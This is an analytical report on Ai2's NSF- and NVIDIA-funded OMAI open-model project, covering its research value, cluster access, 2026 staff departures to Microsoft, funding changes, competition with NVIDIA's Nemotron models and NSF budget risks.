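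A download shows only that a computer requested a file. A server may download the same model every time it restarts, and a student may download one, try a single question and delete it. Download counts can also miss important uses. One copy on a university's storage system may serve a whole department. The counts also leave out developers who read about a failed experiment and decide not to repeat it, though Ai2's argument depends on such users.

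Ai2 could get better evidence by asking groups that train models which experiments they skipped because of its releases, and how much computing those experiments would have used. The answers would give a rough but direct estimate of the computing saved.

### Whether lessons from weaker models transfer

The best closed and open-weight models are much stronger than Olmo. Methods that work for a model with 32 billion parameters may not suit one with a trillion, and a training recipe becomes less useful once others have found a better one.

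Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training until he left Ai2 in June 2026, shares some of this concern. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he judges that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind other laboratories' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. He mentions that other laboratories are improving quickly in agent training and in on-policy distillation, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them.

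He also says that Ai2 was slow to react to reasoning models, although it had been doing similar work, and that it released Olmo 3 in November 2025 instead of the planned June or July. In the worked example, delays like these reduce the share of experiments that other groups can avoid.

Some lessons carry over between models of different sizes. Ai2 relies on this when it trains small models on different datasets and uses their scores to choose data for a large one, although such predictions often fail. Data choices may also stay useful longer than exact settings, and much of Olmo 3's development went into choosing data. But a company trying to build the strongest possible model probably has little to learn from Olmo's post-training. If it does learn something, it can keep its own results private, so some of the savings from Ai2's openness go to closed developers.

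The objection matters much less for research on how models work, because Olmo only has to resemble other models in the respect being studied. The pattern that He and colleagues found in Olmo 2 also appeared in Llama and Qwen, and Mo and colleagues found that models from several developers relied on drug-name endings.

Lambert makes a similar distinction. He considers research infrastructure Ai2's best work, because public recipes let other people investigate very specific questions about training, more than Ai2 could ever answer alone. When he visited a leading university, many graduate students told him they were building on Olmo. His two judgments are compatible, because a recipe can be too old for building a competitive model and still be the best one available to study.

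### Who can use the GPUs

Only Ai2's own researchers are known to have direct access to the cluster. OMAI's four university teams may also have access, though no arrangement for them appears in the launch post. Ai2 described no way for outside scientists to apply for GPU time, although some statements at the launch could suggest that they can run jobs on the cluster. An NSF official spoke of "open, shared resources", and Smith described computing that benefits a broader group of researchers.

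Scientists, by contrast, apply for time on public supercomputers such as Horizon and then run their own projects. Ai2 has also benefited from this system, generating training data for Olmo 3 on Frontier, a public machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which awards time based on proposals.

| | OMAI cluster | OMAI releases | Public supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Ai2's researchers, possibly its university partners | anyone | scientists with approved proposals |
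| Who chooses the project | Ai2's leaders and teams | the user | the user, subject to review |
| Who provides the computing | OMAI | the user | the public machine |
| Main limit | competition within Ai2 | the user's own hardware | the amount of time awarded |

Open releases can reach far more people than a cluster can. A thousand groups can use the same checkpoint at once without slowing one another down, and nobody has to write a proposal or stop when an allocation runs out.

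But they need their own computers. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, fully retraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes at least 112 GB of GPU memory, which means two H100s. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need less memory. Ai2 also makes the Olmicro models, which *Introducing Olmicro* presents as a way to study training on modest hardware. The smallest needs about 4.4 GB by the same rule, which many gaming computers can provide.

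Open releases help least when a group's idea requires a large new training run. A materials scientist who wants to pretrain a model on a different mix of data can use Ai2's code and learn from its mistakes, but she still has to rent GPUs, apply for time on a public machine or persuade Ai2 to do the run.

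## Staff losses, funding and dependence on NVIDIA

Ai2 needs people who know how to do large training runs, and money to pay them, to do these runs for other scientists. In 2026, many of its most experienced model builders left, and its main donor changed how it gives money.

### Who left and who stayed

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 told its staff that Ali Farhadi, chief executive since July 2023, was stepping down. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had been discussing the departure for about six months, so the talks began roughly a month after NSF and NVIDIA announced the OMAI award.

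Later in March, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was going to Microsoft with three others, including Olmo leader Hanna Hajishirzi and Molmo leader Ranjay Krishna. A week earlier, Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 at an NVIDIA conference, where Hajishirzi joined a panel on open models with NVIDIA's chief executive. By mid-May, at least ten former Ai2 people were at Microsoft.

| Person | Work at Ai2 | What happened in 2026 |
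|---|---|---|
| Ali Farhadi | chief executive | left in March, joined Microsoft |
| Sophie Lebrecht | chief operating officer | left in March, joined Microsoft |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | co-led Olmo, co-principal investigator of OMAI | joined Microsoft |
| Ranjay Krishna | led Molmo | joined Microsoft |
| Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan, Jake Poznanski | researchers, including core members of the Olmo team | at Microsoft by May |
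| Nathan Lambert | worked on Olmo's post-training | left in June to work on open models elsewhere |
| Peter Clark | founding member | became interim chief executive in March |
| Noah Smith | leads OMAI | stayed |
| Iz Beltagy | member of the original Olmo team | back by May as Olmo research lead |

The group that left for Microsoft joined its Superintelligence team, which develops advanced models to reduce the company's dependence on OpenAI. An Ai2 spokesperson told GeekWire that the institute had seen "a small number of departures". Ten people are only about 5 percent of Ai2's staff, but most of the named researchers built models, so OMAI's loss was far greater than their share of the staff.

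Lambert's departure was separate. In his farewell post on Interconnects, he writes that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3 and that he never got another big post-training project started. He also says Ai2 is going through a "rebuild", with plenty of resources left for research. People are usually kind in farewell posts, so the stalled work is probably better evidence of Ai2's situation than the praise.

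Ai2's openness makes these losses less damaging. New staff can study the data, code, training logs and checkpoints behind Olmo 3, whereas a closed laboratory might have kept much of that in private notes or people's heads. Those records can't give them the judgment that comes from rescuing a failing run, which is one reason Beltagy's return matters. He was still leading Olmo research on 30 July, when he explained to visitors at Ai2's office how the institute scales up a large training run.

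Hajishirzi may still have a formal role in OMAI. She kept her professorship at the University of Washington, and in April Ai2's *NSF Mid-Scale RI-2* page still listed her under the university's name as a co-principal investigator. Ai2's May launch post mentioned a co-principal investigator at the university without naming them. She can therefore remain on the project without working at Ai2, though she presumably has less time for it, and her new employer builds competing models. Smith's position is clearer, since the federal award record, NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, still named him as principal investigator in June.

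Ai2 doesn't appear to have found a permanent chief executive. AI Engineer lists Clark as interim in a profile that includes figures from August, and Ai2 announced no appointment in its news posts from August through November. Hilf wants someone with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and he admits that few people have all three. Clark has experience of day-to-day management, having done the job after founding chief executive Oren Etzioni left in 2022. But a new leader could change Ai2's priorities partway through a five-year project.

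### The cost of competing as a nonprofit

Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf called it "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

He is right about the frontier. OMAI's whole budget averages about $30 million a year, and much of that is equipment.

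The argument is weaker for models one step below the frontier. Arcee spent about $20 million on Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, all the computing for Olmo 3, including experiments, would cost $16.7 million. Ai2 could therefore attempt a model like Trinity Large every year or two, although a failure would be expensive. The Decoder reports that Trinity Large took about half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. Marin's developers trained an even larger open model, but with donated computing.

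Hilf was also talking about philanthropic money, while OMAI's money comes from a federal agency and a chip company. As long as the award lasts, Ai2's donors don't have to pay for all the computing behind its largest models. After 2030, they would have to pay the full cost.

### The Fund for Science and Technology

Paul Allen funded Ai2 through his company Vulcan, and his estate continued to fund it after his death. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. FFST launched publicly in August 2025, the same month as the OMAI award, and also supports bioscience and environmental work.

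In March 2026, unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that FFST was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with a process in which the institute submits proposals. They also expected the fund to favor real-world uses of AI over open foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. By May, GeekWire was reporting that the move to proposals had already happened. The only evidence for the preference for applied work is still what those people expected.

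FFST responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its broader strategies. Both statements are consistent with the report, because Ai2 can keep the same mission and still have to justify each part of its work separately.

With an annual budget, Ai2's leaders can move money to whatever turns out to need it, but in a proposal they have to say in advance what the money will achieve. That is fairly easy for a tool that tracks illegal fishing, but much harder for a base language model. Most of the computing behind Olmo 3 went into experiments, many of which failed, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones would be useful.

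OMAI can't replace FFST's support. Ai2 is advertising a postdoctoral job at $159,650 a year. If its roughly 200 staff earned that on average, salaries alone would come to about $32 million a year, more than twice the average of $15 million a year from NSF's award. Ai2 is a large expense even for FFST, which would have about $155 million a year for all its fields if it spent 5 percent of its $3.1 billion annually.

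Hilf said in March that Ai2 had full funding for all the programs it planned for 2026, so next year will be the first real test of the new process.

Some of Ai2's newest projects fit the reported preference for applied work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for an open-source tool that projects climate change over the next five to 50 years. Ai2 will extend Google's weather model NeuralGCM by adding the ocean and making it more reliable in a warmer world. Google is a new funder, but its gift, including the credits, is less than 5 percent of OMAI's budget and pays for climate work.

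The postdoctoral job is another example. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* describes CellOLMo, a project that will combine an open language model such as Olmo with data on individual brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. Its researchers want to know whether a model that has learned biological language does better than one trained only on molecular data.

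CellOLMo gives Ai2 a practical reason to keep improving its Olmo language models, since better ones might help biologists. The climate project, however, starts from a model that Google built, which shows that Ai2 can do applied work without pretraining its own model.

Hilf said the changes didn't affect existing commitments and specifically named the NSF and NVIDIA project. Clark said OMAI had a broad, experienced team that could provide continuity. The commitment is credible because Ai2 has a formal agreement with NSF. But the public abstract is worded loosely enough that Ai2 could honor the agreement and still stop trying to compete with the best open-weight models.

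### Whether there will be another flagship Olmo

By June 2026, the core of the Olmo team had moved to Microsoft, Lambert was leaving, and the main donor reportedly preferred to fund other work, so there was good reason to doubt that Ai2 would pretrain another large Olmo.

Ai2's public statements, however, suggested with varying clarity that it would keep pretraining large models. Hilf said in March that work on Olmo would continue. In May, a spokesperson said only that Ai2 was still developing a "fully open AI ecosystem", which an institute could do without pretraining large models. Ai2 published a more specific comment from Clark on 1 May, that teams were starting on the next generation of models under OMAI. Beltagy went further in the launch post for the cluster, listing "scaled pretraining" among his team's planned research.

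Olmo-core 3, the training software that Ai2 released in October, is the best evidence that the institute was still working toward a new large model several months after the departures. Wiggers calls the software one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo, and Ai2 would have had little reason to build it if the institute had decided to stop pretraining large models.

As of early December 2026, Olmo 3.1 is still Ai2's flagship model, a year after it came out. The models Ai2 released in late November and early December show that it can still pretrain and post-train, but none has more than 8 billion parameters or replaces Olmo 3.1.

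The lack of a flagship model isn't strong evidence that Ai2 has given up. Even on 1,024 B300s, pretraining a very large model would take one to three months, followed by post-training and testing. A model whose training began when Olmo-core 3 came out might well not be ready yet.

The next major model may also not be a text-only Olmo. In the May launch post, Ai2 said its language and vision work was converging on models that natively handle several kinds of data. Its August newsletter mentioned forthcoming multimodal models, agents that use tools, and open models for scientific communities, but no flagship language model. A single multimodal model would fit the terms of the award.

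Ai2's target for the first major OMAI model is around February 2027. A short delay would mean little, since Olmo 3 came out several months later than planned. If most of 2027 passed without a large model, the doubts from June would look justified.

### NVIDIA as donor, supplier and competitor

NVIDIA contributes slightly more than half of OMAI's budget. It also makes the GPUs in the cluster and develops its own open models, called Nemotron.

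The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that NVIDIA plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, almost 340 times its contribution to OMAI, also over five years. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, while the largest Olmo has 32 billion. NVIDIA reports a score of 82 percent for Ultra on Ai2's IFBench test, compared with 68.1 percent for Olmo 3.1 Think. It trained Ultra partly with on-policy distillation from several teacher models, one of the areas where Lambert sees fully open recipes falling behind.

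NVIDIA is also fairly open about how it makes these models. Its *LLM Info* (2026) describes Nemotron as a family of open-weight models published with datasets, training recipes and reinforcement-learning environments. However, The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* reports that the company published only parts of the data for Nano Omni, along with its weights and training pipelines. Much of that model's synthetic data came from other developers' models, including Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, as did some of Olmo 3's post-training data.

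Ai2 therefore can't count on being the only American developer that shows how its models work. Nemotron will often be the better choice for a company that just wants a strong model to adapt. Ai2 still has an advantage with researchers who need all the pretraining data, or checkpoints from throughout training. It would lose much of that advantage if NVIDIA published those for its large models too.

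NVIDIA has reasons to keep supporting Ai2 even though the two compete. It makes its money mainly from hardware, so it benefits when people train and run open models on its GPUs, whoever developed them. According to The Decoder, the $26 billion plan is partly a way to keep developers on NVIDIA hardware and partly a response to Chinese open models. Support for Ai2 serves both purposes at a tiny fraction of the cost. Ai2's engineers have also written free software for training large models on B300s, which makes those machines more useful to other customers.

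Ai2 gets a cluster that it might not have been able to afford, from the company that knows the hardware best. The arrangement also has risks:

- NVIDIA could decide that Nemotron does enough for open AI and give nothing when the servers need replacing.
- Ai2 could become so used to NVIDIA's hardware and software that changing suppliers would take months of engineering.
- A donor with competing models might want a say in what Ai2 builds or publishes. NSF's supervision of the federal award should limit this.

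Ai2's published recipe for Olmo 3 evidently doesn't depend on NVIDIA hardware. Amirkhanyan and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter model on Google's TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's GPUs, and matched Ai2's results for both pretraining and midtraining on data held out from training. But Google's engineers did this with their own software, and the model was small and dense. Ai2 built its new system for large mixture-of-experts models around the fast links inside NVIDIA servers, so moving it to other chips would probably take much more work.

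### NSF's budget

The $56.9 million that NSF had not yet committed to OMAI in June 2026 comes to about $14 million a year if it is spread over fiscal years 2027 to 2030.

The Trump administration has twice proposed deep cuts to the agency. For fiscal year 2026, it requested $3.9 billion, 56.9 percent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress largely rejected the administration's proposals for the science agencies. Many agencies received roughly flat funding for 2026, but the administration proposed similar cuts for 2027, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of scientific societies.

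OMAI has some protection because its money comes from NSF's construction account. For 2026, the administration wanted to increase that account from its 2024 level of $234 million to $251 million while cutting the agency as a whole by more than half. However, $201 million of that was for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, the project that includes the Horizon supercomputer. The track that pays for OMAI would have received much less than NSF had once planned:

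| Fiscal year | NSF's earlier plan for RI-2 | Later request |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90 million | $25 million |
| 2027 | $100 million | $30 million |

*The earlier plan comes from NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2025.*

The lower requests probably hurt future applicants more than OMAI. NSF needs less money for the track because it plans no new awards, and $30 million is about twice OMAI's average yearly share. However, other projects also need some of that money, and Congress may not provide the full amount. APS News (2026) reports that AI remains one of the administration's priorities in the 2027 request. This makes OMAI a less likely target for cuts than most NSF projects. A delayed payment seems more plausible than a cancellation, and Ai2 could handle a delay more easily now that it has the cluster.

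### After July 2030

When the award ends, the models, data and code will stay available as long as someone hosts them, and anyone with a copy can keep using them. But Ai2 can't renew the award, so someone else will have to pay for the updates and the low-cost service that Ai2 has promised researchers.

By then, the B300s will be more than four years old. Old GPUs can still be useful. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in 2025 on H100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Old GPUs also still work well for small models, experiments and answering scientists' questions. But they become a poor choice for the largest runs, because newer machines do the same work faster and with less electricity, and old parts fail more often.

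Electricity shouldn't be the main problem. If the cluster has 1,024 GPUs and uses 2.2 megawatts around the clock, a year's power would cost about $1.5 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing the cluster by renting 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost far more, almost $18 million a year. NSF's high-end rule for operating costs would allow only $7.5 million for a project of OMAI's size, and that has to cover staff too.

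NSF could pay for some of this from its ordinary research budget, but the administration wants to cut the agency deeply, and that budget lacks the construction account's separate protection. NVIDIA could donate newer machines. FFST might be willing to pay for the service, since helping scientists use AI is much closer to its reported preferences than pretraining.

Ai2 may therefore find it easier to pay for running a service than for training the next generation of models behind it. It could then adapt another developer's model, as it did when it built two of the three Molmo 2 models on Qwen. Scientists would still get a useful tool, but they might no longer be able to check what data its base model was trained on.
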